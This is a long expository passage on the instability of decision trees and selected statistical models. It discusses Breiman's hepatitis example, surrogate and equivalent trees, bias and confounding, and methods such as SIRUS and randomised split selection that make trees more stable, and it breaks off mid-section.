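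Error bars on the coefficients of a selected model can also be too narrow, because analysts usually calculate them as if the model had been chosen before seeing the data. Suppose an analyst keeps a variable only if its estimated effect is at least two standard errors from zero, and then reports the usual 95 per cent interval. When the variable is kept, the interval contains a true effect of one standard error only about 84 per cent of the time, and it never contains a true effect of zero. In a reply to Breiman's 2001 paper, the statistician David Cox warned that formal intervals assume idealised conditions and are often "lower bounds to real uncertainty". He advised analysts to avoid automatic variable selection or, if they could not, to examine carefully how it affected their conclusions.

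An analyst can still report uncertainty about structure, for example by stating that B was the top split in 55 per cent of refits and A in the rest. This partly answers the objection, and the analyst can keep the tree, which may still predict well. But anyone who reads that figure will stop treating B as the main factor, and one small tree can no longer show the whole result.

### Does accuracy guarantee reliable information?

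Breiman argued that a model's conclusions describe the model's own mechanism, and that they tell people about nature only if the model imitates nature well. He considered predictive accuracy the best test of that, so he held that more accurate models give more reliable information. He recommended looking first for the most accurate model, rather than the simplest model, and then working out why it succeeds.

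His main example was a data set with 19 variables on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. A doctor, Peter Gregory, had concluded that variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 were the important ones. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron ran a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples. None of the four variables was selected in more than 60 per cent of them, so Diaconis and Efron warned against taking the original list too seriously.

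Breiman then compared two models of the same patients. Predicting that everyone would survive gave an error rate of 20.6 per cent. Logistic regression with all the variables lowered it to 17.4 per cent, and a random forest to 12.3 per cent. The forest's importance scores singled out variables 12 and 17, and a forest with either one alone had an error rate of 14.3 per cent. Breiman argued that logistic regression had failed to identify these variables because it extracted so little information from the data. He added that Gregory's list had looked unstable because 12 and 17 were surrogates for each other, so the selected models included sometimes one and sometimes the other.

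The example does show that a weak model is a poor guide to which variables matter. Variable 12 clearly helps to predict death, but the regression's coefficients barely reflected this. Efron pointed out in reply, however, that 12 or 17 appeared in only 60 per cent of the bootstrap samples, compared with 59 per cent for variable 19 alone. Even with the two surrogates counted as one variable, 40 per cent of the samples had neither. Breiman also did not report how much the forest's importance scores changed when he perturbed the data, so the example cannot show that the forest's greater accuracy made them more stable.

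Instability does the most damage when two models are very different but about equally accurate, as Breiman's refitted trees were. Their accuracy then gives no reason to believe one over the other.

Two larger studies seem to disagree about whether accuracy and stability go together. Gan and colleagues found almost no association between them, but Liu and Udell found that importance rankings became more stable as models became more accurate. They set aside 30 per cent of the cases in each of 25 data sets for testing and trained models on smaller and smaller portions of the rest, with 200 bootstrap samples for each portion.

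The studies varied accuracy in different ways, which probably explains the difference. Liu and Udell changed the amount of data. More data reduces the error in both a model's predictions and the scores it uses to rank variables. Gan and colleagues kept each data set's training size the same and compared different methods on it, or one method across data sets. A better algorithm can make better predictions from the same cases without making it any clearer which of two similar variables is stronger. For doctors who want a more stable list of risk factors, recruiting more patients is therefore likely to help more than switching to a more accurate algorithm.

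Liu and Udell also found some support for simple models. When accuracy was high, ranking variables by the size of their logistic regression coefficients gave the most stable results. When accuracy was low, a boosted ensemble of trees with Shapley values did better. But ordinary logistic regression gives every variable a coefficient, so this result does not apply to equations with only a few variables.

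### Warranted trust and felt trust

The arguments so far concern warranted trust, the confidence that the evidence justifies. Felt trust, the confidence that people actually have in a model, can be higher or lower. Turney's engineers were justified in losing confidence in their changing trees. Turney thought that stability matters most to people who do not understand how a learning algorithm works, even if they can easily read the rules it produces.

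One researcher observed the engineers' reaction among his own clients, and the doctor in Bertsimas and Digalakis's example of a retrained tree is hypothetical. Neither account measures how much trust people lose, or whether they lose less when someone explains why the model changed.

A user's trust in a model can also fall further than it should. A doctor who sees one tree replace another may become suspicious even if both contain the same questions in a different order and give every patient the same prediction. Conversely, Turney's constant procedure would never unsettle anyone, because its answer never changes, but it deserves no trust.

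The more common danger is probably too much trust, because most people see only one model. The engineers had several batches of data and could watch the trees change, but the Colorado judges saw a single tree, and at least one of them found in it what he already believed. Bertsimas and Digalakis cite research showing that people are more willing to use algorithms that they understand and can modify. People may therefore trust a readable tree even if its splits would change when it was refit. If Breiman had shown the judges ten trees, each grown without a different tenth of the cases, they could have counted how many still split on District N.

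## Can unstable models agree, and can stable ones mislead?

How stable a finding looks depends partly on its wording. In the hepatitis data that Breiman and Efron argued over, "fluid in the abdomen predicts death" held in about a third of refits, but "some sign of a failing liver predicts death" may have held in nearly all of them. A stable finding can still be wrong, because refitting cannot expose an error that every refit repeats.

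### What the hepatitis refits had in common

Peter Gregory selected four variables from the hepatitis data: malaise, ascites (fluid in the abdomen), bilirubin (a pigment that builds up when the liver fails) and the physician's prognosis. *Computer-Intensive Methods in Statistics* (Diaconis and Efron, 1983) describes how the statistician Gail Gong repeated the entire selection on 500 bootstrap samples.

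The procedure described in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation* (Efron and Gong, 1983) first tested each variable separately and kept the 13 significant at the 5 per cent level. It then added these to a logistic regression one at a time until no other variable was significant at the 10 per cent level, which left five. A last round at the 5 per cent level dropped age. Each step used only patients with no missing values among the variables it considered.

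When each variable was tested separately, albumin, a blood protein made by the liver, was the most significant, and ascites, a buildup of fluid in the abdomen, came second. But the second step dropped albumin and kept ascites. This is typical when one variable can act as a surrogate for another. The two are medically linked, because a shortage of albumin helps fluid leak into the abdomen. A doctor who saw only the final equation would not have guessed that albumin had ranked first.

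Breiman identified variables 12 and 17, ascites and albumin, as surrogates, and checked them against the ten bootstrap samples that Diaconis and Efron printed. The procedure selected ascites in five samples and albumin in two, but never both together, so one or the other appeared in seven. Breiman argued that each must appear less than half the time because it displaces the other, which is not quite right, since one could appear in 80 per cent of samples and the other in 20. But his main point holds. If a procedure always picks exactly one of two equally good surrogates, a claim that it will pick a particular one is right only half the time, while a claim that it will pick one of the two is always right.

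The hepatitis data are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If ascites appeared at random in five of ten samples and albumin in two, there would be a 22 per cent chance that no sample contained both. The figures for all 500 samples are no more convincing. Efron and Gong report that the procedure selected ascites in 37 per cent and malaise in 35 per cent. If it had selected those two independently, at least one would have appeared in 59 per cent, so Efron's figure of 60 per cent for ascites or albumin could arise without surrogates. Neither side of the argument reported how often ascites and albumin appeared together, which would be the more useful number.

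Breiman's forests are better evidence. A forest with both variables predicted no better than a forest with either one, so albumin added nothing once ascites was known. But in logistic regression, ascites alone had an error rate of 15.7 per cent and albumin alone 19.3 per cent, so they were not fully interchangeable. Breiman also suspected that their correlation had distorted the full regression, but removing each one separately changed little. In his reply to Efron, he noted that deleting one of two correlated variables may do no harm while deleting both does a lot, but he did not report the effect of deleting both from the hepatitis data.

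The two variables were probably surrogates, but this explains only part of the instability. Models of Gregory's type also had little predictive power. The final equation misclassified 21 of the 133 patients with complete data, or 15.8 per cent, and Efron and Gong's bootstrap correction raised the estimated error rate to 20.3 per cent. Predicting that everyone would survive does about as well. Because good equations predicted little better than bad ones, the selection would have been erratic even without surrogates.

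### Different trees for the same rule

Surrogates make models nearly equivalent. Two decision trees can also be exactly equivalent and still look different, like the earlier pair that split on age and prior offences in opposite orders. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, give the simplest case, a rule that predicts "ill" only if tests A and B are both positive. One tree has A at the top and the other has B:

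| A | B | Path in the A-first tree | Path in the B-first tree | Both predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | A | B | Healthy |
| Negative | Positive | A | B, then A | Healthy |
| Positive | Negative | A, then B | B | Healthy |
| Positive | Positive | A, then B | B, then A | Ill |

The order is arbitrary, but importance scores based on impurity depend on it. Suppose each test is positive in half the patients, independently of the other, and the rule is always correct. In the A-first tree, the split on A lowers the average Gini impurity from 0.375 to 0.25, and the split on B lowers it to zero. B's importance score is therefore twice A's, even though A is at the top.

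This effect is larger with longer rules. If illness requires ten such tests to be positive, the importance doubles with each level of the tree, so the last test gets half of the total and the first gets about a thousandth. McTavish and colleagues added two irrelevant variables to simulated data of this kind and fitted three equivalent trees, changing only the random seed. The importances varied widely, and some useful variables scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones.

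The order also matters when a result is missing. If B is negative and A is unknown, the patient is healthy under the rule, but a nurse who follows the A-first tree can't get past the first question. McTavish and colleagues randomly deleted half the values in four data sets. Using the rule gave a definite prediction for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the tree's path.

One way to find equivalent trees is to rewrite each one as a logical formula and simplify it. For the rule "ill if A or B", a tree that tests A first has two paths to "ill", "A" and "not A, but B". A tree that tests B first has the paths "B" and "not B, but A". Both pairs simplify to "A or B", so the trees are equivalent.

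They applied this to all trees up to three levels deep whose score was within 0.02 of the best, where the score is the error rate plus 0.01 for each leaf. The table gives averages over five training sets from each source:

| Data | Near-best trees | Without redundant splits | Distinct rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (accepting a shop's offer) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
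| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

On the COMPAS data there were six trees for every distinct rule. But much of this duplication is trivial, because it comes from final splits whose two leaves predict the same class. Without such splits, there were fewer than two trees per rule on COMPAS and at most 2.6 on the other data sets. Equivalent trees therefore explain some of the variety that Breiman described, but thousands of different rules can still be almost equally accurate.

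Duplicates also distort any summary that counts trees, because a rule that can be written as many different trees gets extra weight. In a simulation with known importances, keeping one tree per rule brought McTavish and colleagues' estimates more than a fifth closer to the known values.

Their method may count equivalent trees as different, because a rule can have several equally short formulas and the program may not always choose the same one. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) point this out in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, and note that the method cannot count trees as equivalent when they are not. They also show that the simplification can take exponentially long for some trees, and prove that much faster algorithms can determine whether two trees are equivalent. Two trees differ only if some case could follow a path to "ill" in one and a path to "healthy"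 in the other. Trees with three levels have at most eight paths each, so there are at most 64 pairs to compare.

Turney's agreement measure also identifies equivalent trees. He proved that, for yes/no variables, two rules agree on 100 per cent of cases exactly when they are logically equivalent, provided that every combination of values can occur among the test cases. In practice, the analyst draws a finite number of cases and could miss a rare disagreement, but this is unlikely for trees with three levels. If two such trees disagree, a path in one conflicts with a path in the other. Together the two paths contain at most six different tests, so at least one in 64 combinations follows both, and 10,000 random cases would almost certainly include one.

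### Stability that comes from the procedure

Turney uses "bias" to mean a procedure's tendency to favour some models over others. His constant procedure, which is perfectly stable but ignores the data, is the extreme case. He argues that strengthening a bias always makes a procedure more stable, whether or not the bias points towards the truth.

The two-test example shows how this works. Suppose that B is truly the better test by half a standard error, and that the program gives one of the tests a head start. Under the normal approximation used earlier, the results are:

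| Head start, in standard errors | B wins | Two fresh samples disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for B | 99% | 1% |
| None | 69% | 43% |
| 0.5 for A | 50% | 50% |
| 2 for A | 7% | 12% |

Turney's claim is too broad, because a small head start for A cancels B's real advantage and makes the choice less stable. But a strong preference for either A or B stabilises the choice. With a large head start for A, the program chooses far more consistently than an unbiased one, but it is wrong 93 per cent of the time. Turney was willing to accept a slight bias away from the truth if it increased stability more than it reduced accuracy. That may suit someone who needs consistent forecasts, but it is a poor choice for an engineer who wants to know which machine to repair.

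Ordinary tree-growing programs have a bias of this kind. They score each variable by its best cut, so a variable with many possible cuts has more chances to score well by luck. Sex, recorded as male or female, has only one possible cut, while age may have dozens.

Suppose that neither of two unrelated variables has any connection with the outcome. One is a yes/no variable that divides the patients in half. The table gives the approximate probability, in large samples, that the program prefers the other:

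| The other variable | Possible cuts | Program prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1 | 50% |
| Low, medium or high, equally common | 2 | 65% |
| Continuous, cut anywhere between the 10th and 90th percentiles | Very many | About 90% |

Recruiting more patients does not change these percentages. In the last row, two completely separate samples would both put the continuous variable at the top about 80 per cent of the time. An analyst who checked only the name of the top variable would judge the result stable and might report it as a discovery. Comparing the thresholds as well would give the analyst reason for doubt, because the best cut on an irrelevant variable varies widely between fresh samples.

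One can detect this bias directly by shuffling the outcomes among the patients and refitting the tree many times. Shuffling destroys any real association, so any remaining pattern comes from the procedure. If age is still the top variable in 90 per cent of the shuffled data sets, its place at the top of the real tree is very little evidence that it is associated with the outcome. The check is most useful for lower splits, where few cases are left and the tree has often already split on the strongest variables.

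### Errors in the data

A confounder is a factor that affects the outcome and is also linked to another variable. It can produce a false conclusion that is extremely stable. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Forty per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild cases die. A drug has no effect on survival, but doctors give it to 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones.

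Of the 500 patients who took the drug, 170 (34 per cent) died, compared with 80 (16 per cent) of the 500 who did not. If nobody recorded severity, a tree will probably split on the drug. The difference of 18 percentage points is almost seven standard errors, so the split will survive nearly any deletion or resampling, and a larger sample will make it more stable. The split is sound as a forecast, because patients on the drug are more likely to die, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the drug kills them.

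Breiman gives a real example of a conclusion that went beyond what its data could support. A university statistician looked for sex discrimination in faculty salaries, using a regression that included gender and measures of academic performance, such as papers published and teaching record. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5 per cent level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that the analysts had concentrated on the model and neglected whether the data could answer the question. If the records left out something that affects pay and differs between men and women, such as academic field, refitting would not have helped, because every refit would have left it out too.

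A biased sample can even create an association that does not exist in the population. Suppose that 10 per cent of people have disease A, 10 per cent have disease B, and having one does not affect the chance of having the other. A clinic admits only people with at least one of the two. Of its patients with A, 10 per cent also have B, but all of its patients without A have B, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. A tree fitted to the clinic's records would make A appear to protect almost completely against B, and so would a tree fitted to any bootstrap sample of those records.

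Resampling can also make a chance pattern in one small data set look stable. In a reply to Breiman, Cox warned that the bootstrap and cross-validation may give a "misleading illusion of stability" when a logistic regression has so many variables that some equation separates the two classes perfectly. With 20 patients and 19 measurements, for example, a linear equation can almost always separate the ill from the healthy without error, even if the measurements are random numbers. The same equation also separates every bootstrap sample perfectly, because each sample is drawn from the same patients. If the measurements are random, however, the equation would classify new patients no better than chance.

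### Testing a claim

Before accepting a claim read off a model, an analyst can ask at what level of description it survives perturbation, and which errors would survive with it. The hepatitis refits show how much the level matters:

| The selected variables include | Ten printed samples | All 500 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly Gregory's four and no others | 0 | Not reported |
| Ascites | 5 | 37% |
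| Ascites or albumin | 7 | 60% |
| Ascites, albumin or bilirubin | 10 | Not reported |

All three variables in the last row are signs of a failing liver, and at least one of them appears in every printed sample. But broader claims hold in more samples whether or not they are meaningful. If the three variables were unrelated but selected just as often, at least one would still appear in eight or nine samples out of ten. The broadest claim, that at least one of the 19 variables predicts death, would hold whenever the procedure selected any variable. An analyst should therefore choose the group for a medical reason before looking at the refits, then compare how often at least one of its variables appears with how often that would happen if they were selected independently.

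A doctor also learns less from the broader claim that patients with failing livers are more likely to die. Doctors already know this, and it doesn't help them choose which blood test to order.

The second question needs evidence from outside the refits, and the right evidence depends on the suspected error:

| Possible error | Why refits repeat it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for variables with many cuts | They use the same procedure | Refitting with shuffled outcomes |
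| Accident of one data set | They share the same cases | New cases from the same source |
| Confounding | They lack the same variable | Measuring that variable, or an experiment |
| Biased sample | They draw on the same selected people | Cases collected in a different way |

Missing values are an obvious possible source of bias in the hepatitis analysis. The final equation left out 22 of the 155 patients, each missing a value for at least one of its four variables. If doctors had run fewer tests on the patients closest to death, all 500 bootstrap analyses would have tended to leave out such patients. Comparing the death rates of patients with and without complete records would be a simple first check.

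## How can a single tree or rule set be made more stable?

A fitting procedure can return the same structure more often because it identifies the best candidate more reliably, or because it chooses consistently among candidates that perform almost equally well. Only the first reduces uncertainty about the process behind the data. Consistent choice can still be useful because it makes the result repeatable, and a hospital, for example, may not want to retrain its staff every time someone refits a tree.

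### More data, stronger bias and memory

Turney named three ways to improve stability: collect more data, strengthen the procedure's bias, or have the procedure store the model it produced last time.

More data directly reduces uncertainty about which candidate tree or rule set is best, unless the candidates are equally good. But few hospitals can recruit sixteen times as many patients to distinguish between candidates that perform almost equally well.

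A stronger bias can exclude some models or demand more evidence for them. For example, a program might allow cuts only at each variable's nine deciles, the values below which 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent of the cases fall. With 500 cases and 40 variables, this leaves 360 candidates for the top split instead of almost 20,000, and removes most of the near ties between neighbouring thresholds. A restriction reduces uncertainty if it adds knowledge that the data lacked, as when engineers drop a gauge they know is faulty. If they drop one of two good gauges just to keep the tree stable, the tree will always use the other, but they learn nothing about which gauge is better.

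Turney only sketched the idea of a procedure with memory. After each refit, it compares the new model with the old one and returns one of them, depending on how much accuracy and stability the user wants. Suppose that tests A and B are equally good, and that a program keeps last year's top test unless the other leads by at least two standard errors in a new batch of patients. Under the normal approximation used earlier, the top test changes in about 2 per cent of new batches, compared with 50 per cent for a program without memory. However, the first year's choice was due to chance, and the program usually keeps it.

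Memory can also preserve a mistake. If B is truly better by one standard error, the first batch will put A on top 16 per cent of the time. A program without memory would then have an 84 per cent chance of correcting this in the next batch, but one using the two-standard-error rule would have only a 16 per cent chance. The benefit of the rule is that ties alone rarely move the top test, so an engineer who sees it change has some reason to look for a cause.

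### Choosing a typical tree

Bertsimas and Digalakis designed a method for a hospital that refits its tree as patients accumulate. The method grows many trees and selects one that resembles the others:

1. Split the training data at random into two batches.
2. Draw many bootstrap samples from the first batch and grow trees on them, with depth limits from 3 to 12 and minimum leaf sizes from 3 to 50 cases.
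3. Do the same with both batches together to get a second collection of trees.
4. For each tree in the second collection, calculate the average path distance to all trees in the first.
5. Measure how well each tree in the second collection predicts held-out cases.
6. Discard any tree that another tree beats on one of these two measures and at least equals on the other.

The remaining trees form a frontier, where a smaller distance always means lower accuracy. On six medical data sets, the frontier contained five trees on average and never more than nine. The analyst then picks one, for example the tree with the smallest distance among those whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best.

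Bertsimas and Digalakis measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The two pairs of sarcoma trees described earlier came from a trial of this method. Ordinary cross-validation, which chooses settings such as tree depth by testing them on held-out parts of the training data, produced the pair that was 11.21 per cent apart. The frontier method produced the pair that was 0.18 per cent apart. This kind of comparison matters to the hospital, but it covers one split of one data set.

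The averages over all six data sets, each split ten times into training and test cases, compare the two ends of the frontier:

| | Most accurate tree | Most stable tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.763 |
| Average distance to the first collection | 4.06% | 2.51% |
| Nodes, including leaves | 55.9 | 43.5 |
| Different variables ranked in the top three, over ten splits | 7.7 | 7.3 |

Bertsimas and Digalakis describe this as a 38 per cent improvement in stability for a 4.6 per cent loss of predictive power. As a share of the tree's advantage over guessing, the loss is about 12 per cent (0.037 out of 0.300). The 38 per cent compares two trees from the method's own frontier, so it does not show how much more stable the method is than ordinary tree-growing. Bertsimas and Digalakis compared the method with ordinary cross-validated trees only on AUC, where its most stable tree did better on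 average in three of the six data sets.

The method picks the stable tree by minimising the same distance that the table reports, so a fairer test would run the whole method on different data and compare the trees it returns. The last row of the table comes closest to that. The figure would be 3 if the ten trees for a data set had agreed on their three most important variables, but it was 7.3 at the stable end, hardly better than at the accurate end. The stable trees were also still large, with about 21 questions each.

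The accuracy figures also need some caution, because the method allows an analyst to use the test data for step 5. The tree that scores best out of many on a test set will usually score higher there than it would on new data. This may be why the most accurate trees beat random forests on two of the six data sets.

A tree close to the centre of a large collection is less likely to depend on a few odd patients. But selecting one tree hides how much the others differed, so the whole collection is more informative. In the data on spleen injuries, every tree split first on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, so a doctor can have some confidence in that split. In the breast-tumour data, the most common choice for the first split was used in only 39 per cent of trees, and the selected tree started with a different variable, which came first in just 22 per cent.

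### Choosing at random between near ties

A less obvious way to stabilise a tree is to make its choices partly random. Hara and Yoshida (2023), in *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning*, start from a definition. The average sensitivity of a procedure on a data set of n cases is

(1/n) × Σ d(T, Tᵢ),

where T is the tree fitted to all the cases, Tᵢ is the tree fitted without case i, and the sum runs over all n cases. The distance d counts the nodes left over in both trees after removing the part they share, starting from the top. If the top splits differ, every node in both trees counts.

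For example, consider trees trained on 100 patients, each with three splits and four leaves, for seven nodes in total. Suppose that deleting any of 95 patients changes nothing, deleting any of three changes the prediction in one leaf (a distance of 2), and deleting either of the last two changes the top split (a distance of 14). The average sensitivity is then (3 × 2 + 2 × 14)/100 = 0.34 nodes. Two trees with the same splits in a different order count as completely different. Hara and Yoshida defend this by arguing that people cannot easily verify that such trees are equivalent.

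Their procedure gives every candidate split a chance of selection that grows with its score. The score is the number of training cases that the best tree starting with that split classifies correctly. The probability is proportional to exp(λ × score), with

λ = 2 × ln(number of candidates)/(ε × best score).

The analyst sets ε. A larger value makes the choice more even, and so more stable, but allows worse splits.

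Hara and Yoshida give an example with two candidate splits that score 90 and 89. Removing a few cases changes the scores to 85 and 86, so a greedy program switches from the first split to the second. With ε = 0.3, the probability that the randomised procedure chooses the first split falls only from 51.3 per cent to 48.7 per cent.

Two independent runs would still disagree half the time. Hara and Yoshida therefore give both runs the same random seed, so they draw the same random numbers. In each round the program draws a candidate split and a number between 0 and 1, and it accepts the split if its probability exceeds the number. Otherwise it draws again. If both runs begin by drawing the first split and the number 0.30, both accept that split. The runs can diverge only when a number falls between 0.487 and 0.513. In this example they choose different splits for fewer than 3 per cent of seeds.

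The resulting stability depends on keeping the same seed. An analyst at another hospital who uses a different seed on the same patients will get the other split about half the time. The procedure makes the result repeatable but provides no further evidence about which split is better. Running it with many seeds would be more informative, since if nearly every seed gives the same split, no other split is close to it in that data set.

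The experiments used a faster version of the procedure, which scores each split on its own instead of finding the best tree below it. In one example on breast-tumour data with ε = 0.3, Hara and Yoshida rebuilt the tree 100 times, each time leaving out a random tenth of the cases. The randomised procedure returned exactly the original tree 72 times and the greedy procedure 10 times. The greedy procedure's most common alternative was very different from the original tree, while the randomised procedure's alternatives mostly differed in small branches.

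Making trees more stable in this way lowered their training accuracy somewhat. On two small medical data sets, average sensitivity hardly changed until ε reached 0.1, and training accuracy began to fall at about the same point. Test accuracy did not always fall with it. Most of six larger data sets showed a similar trade-off. The exception was a genetic data set with trees ten levels deep, where greedy trees tended to be both less stable and less accurate. Hara and Yoshida suspect that the greedy program overfitted, because so few cases reach the lower levels of such deep trees.

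The faster version's training accuracy is proven to be, on average, at least 1 − ε times that of the best single split, but this guarantee is weak. If that split is right for 92 per cent of cases and ε is 0.3, the guaranteed accuracy is only 64 per cent. The upper bound on average sensitivity is a more useful guide to design. It halves when the number of cases doubles and more than doubles with each extra level of depth, which is a good argument for small trees.

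### Searching for the best whole tree

An exact search compares whole trees and returns the one with the best score, so a choice between two nearly equal splits at the top cannot leave it with a poor tree below. Bertsimas and Digalakis report that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones, especially when analysts first reduce the number of variables, but are still unstable.

An exact search removes the errors of the greedy method, but whole trees can still be nearly tied, as in McTavish and colleagues' lists of near-best trees. Equivalent trees with the same number of leaves tie exactly, so the search must use an arbitrary convention to choose between them. A fixed convention, such as alphabetical order, would make the printed tree more stable but no more informative.

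Exact search also takes much more computing. No known method finds an optimal tree quickly in every case, which is why Hara and Yoshida scored one split at a time instead. For small problems the extra computing is worthwhile, because the analyst then knows that any remaining instability comes from the data and the choice of model class rather than from an incomplete search.

### Rules that recur in many trees

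A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each on a different resample of the cases, and chooses each split from a random subset of the variables. It predicts by averaging the trees, which makes it accurate but unreadable. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) uses the forest to find rules that recur across trees, then keeps only those rules.

Their program first grows the forest with cuts only at the deciles of each variable. It turns every node of every tree into a rule made of the questions on the path to that node. It keeps a rule if the share of trees containing it exceeds a threshold, p₀. It then drops any rule that only combines more frequent ones, and averages the predictions of the rest. The program chooses p₀ to make the list as short as possible without a noticeable loss of accuracy, with a limit of 25 rules. It usually needs about ten times as many trees as an ordinary forest,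 because it keeps adding trees until a second run on the same data would return 95 per cent of the same rules.

SIRUS must restrict cuts to deciles. Otherwise, two samples would almost never produce exactly the same threshold on a continuous variable, and rules would rarely recur. With the restriction, two cuts count as the same if they fall at the same decile of their own samples, even if their values differ slightly.

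For 887 passengers of the *Titanic*, the program returned seven rules, such as "if male, 19 per cent survived, else 74 per cent". Bénard and colleagues refitted it with a different tenth of the data left out each time, and any two refits shared five or six rules on average. The rules had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a random forest.

Averaging the rules also distorts the predicted probabilities. The AUC can still be high, because it depends only on how the model ranks passengers. One rule gives women in first and second class a survival rate of 95 per cent. But for a first-class woman who paid £50 and had no parents or children aboard, the seven rules give 74, 56, 95, 50, 35, 64 and 72 per cent, which average to 64. The individual rules are therefore a better guide to the size of a risk than the average.

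Bénard and colleagues tested SIRUS on 19 public data sets, and the table shows their average results. For two refits that each left out a different tenth of the data, stability is twice the number of rules the two lists share, divided by the total number of rules in both lists.

| Method | Rules | Stability | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 9 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Bayesian rule lists (18 data sets) | 6 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
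| RuleFit | 23 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | Unreadable | Not measured | 0.91 |

RuleFit also extracts rules from many trees, but it selects them with the lasso. Rules from the same trees overlap heavily, so the lasso must select among nearly interchangeable rules. Bénard and colleagues gave the other methods the same deciles when measuring stability, so coarser thresholds alone do not explain SIRUS's advantage. But leaving out a tenth of the data is a mild test, and the scores do not correct for overlap by chance.

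SIRUS was also less stable than ordinary trees on four data sets. On one of them, records of congressional votes, the ordinary tree had the same two rules in every refit, while SIRUS returned about seven rules and scored 0.75 for stability. When one split is clearly better than the alternatives, a greedy program finds it every time, and a longer list only adds weaker rules that can change.

The method helps most with near ties. If two surrogates are equally good, some trees in the forest use one and some use the other, so both rules tend to appear with similar frequency and the list usually includes both or neither. When it includes both, the reader sees two related rules instead of one chosen arbitrarily. This conveys more about the process than a single tree does, although the reader still has to recognise that the two rules may describe the same thing.

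A rule whose frequency is near p₀ can still enter the list in one refit and drop out in the next. Bénard and colleagues prove that with enough data, two independent samples almost always give the same list, unless p₀ exactly equals the long-run frequency of some rule. The proof assumes that each tree uses a smaller share of the data as the sample grows.

The main case study of SIRUS resembles the problem that Turney's engineers faced. It covers 1,567 items from a semiconductor production line, with 590 measurements each and 104 failures. SIRUS returned six rules, and two refits had four or five rules in common. One rule gives a failure rate of 4 per cent if measurement 60 is below 5.51 and 17 per cent otherwise. SIRUS had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.71 for a random forest and 0.52 for an ordinary tree, which was barely better than guessing. The rules would give the engineers a short and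 fairly stable list of places to look, but the engineers would still need to check whether changing any of these measurements reduces failures.

*Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for numerical outcomes that replaces the plain average with a weighted sum. It sets the weights by ridge regression to avoid the lasso's abrupt selections. On eight data sets, its stability ranged from 0.58 to 0.96, compared with 0.18 to 0.59 for RuleFit. The 0.96 was for a list with a single rule.

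The loss of accuracy varied widely. For predicting the progression of diabetes, 12 rules left 56 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 55 per cent for a random forest and 67 per cent for an ordinary tree. For house prices, the rules left 30 per cent unexplained and RuleFit 16 per cent. For the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, the rules left 66 per cent unexplained, more than RuleFit (46 per cent) and even an ordinary tree (56 per cent). In this version the program sets p₀ partly to increase stability, which may explain some of the loss.

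The program can print each rule's frequency, but this is not the probability that the rule is true. In data on ozone in Los Angeles, the most frequent rule, which splits at a temperature of 65°F, appeared in only 29 per cent of trees. A rule with one question comes from a tree's top split, and each split could consider only a third of the variables. Temperature was therefore available at the top of about 33 per cent of trees, and nearly all of those split at 65°F.

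### A tree built to resemble a forest

Some readers prefer one tree to a list of overlapping rules. *Beyond Point Prediction* (Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) tested artificial representative trees, which a program assembles from the splits in a random forest. The program tries each split as a one-question tree and measures its average distance to all the trees in the forest. It keeps the closest tree, which is the most typical of the forest, then tries every way of adding one more split and repeats until the distance stops falling. An ordinary tree-building program instead adds the split that best fits the outcomes.

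In the main tests, the distance between two trees depended on which variables they used. On almost all of the 21 benchmark data sets, the variables used were more consistent for the representative trees than for ordinary trees. Prediction errors were similar on most data sets, though slightly lower for ordinary trees on a few.

The difference was clearest in data on 3,683 people from a US health survey, where the trees predicted glycohemoglobin, a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. Mairhöfer and colleagues fitted 200 representative trees to different parts of the data, and all of them used the same seven variables. Ordinary trees always used two variables and never used two others, but varied in which of the rest they used. However, the ordinary trees predicted the marker more accurately.

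This consistency is less impressive than it sounds. The data had only nine variables, so any two sets of seven share at least five. The comparison did not cover thresholds or the order of the questions. The program also builds each tree to match the variables used in the forest, so a test that compares variables favours it.

The two variables that the representative trees left out were sex and smoking status, which offer few possible cuts. If the forest made little use of them partly because tree-growing programs favour variables with many cuts, all 200 trees shared that bias. Using a representative tree reduces the effect of chance in a single greedy search, but it does not remove biases that the trees in the forest share.

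Simulations gave similar results. The two kinds of tree chose variables about equally consistently in three of five scenarios, and representative trees were more consistent in the other two. In one of those two, fifty variables had equally small effects, so no method could reliably pick the same few in fresh data. The representative trees there had one fewer split, so fewer of their variables could differ, which may explain part of their advantage. Representative trees take longer to build because the program has to compare every candidate with the whole forest.

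### Stable predictions from changing trees

The methods so far try to make a tree's structure more stable. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, instead looked for settings that make predictions more stable, then checked whether the structure had also become more stable. They used 127 data sets, mostly from software engineering, with tasks such as finding a configuration that makes a database fast. Measuring each configuration can mean running a real system, so their program measures only a few dozen. It grows a tree from those measurements and uses it to recommend a configuration.

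They ran the program 20 times on each data set with different random seeds. A new seed changes which configurations the program measures, so each tree learns from different cases. For each of 100 test cases per data set, they counted the 20 trees as agreeing if the standard deviation of their predictions was less than 0.35 times that of the true outcomes.

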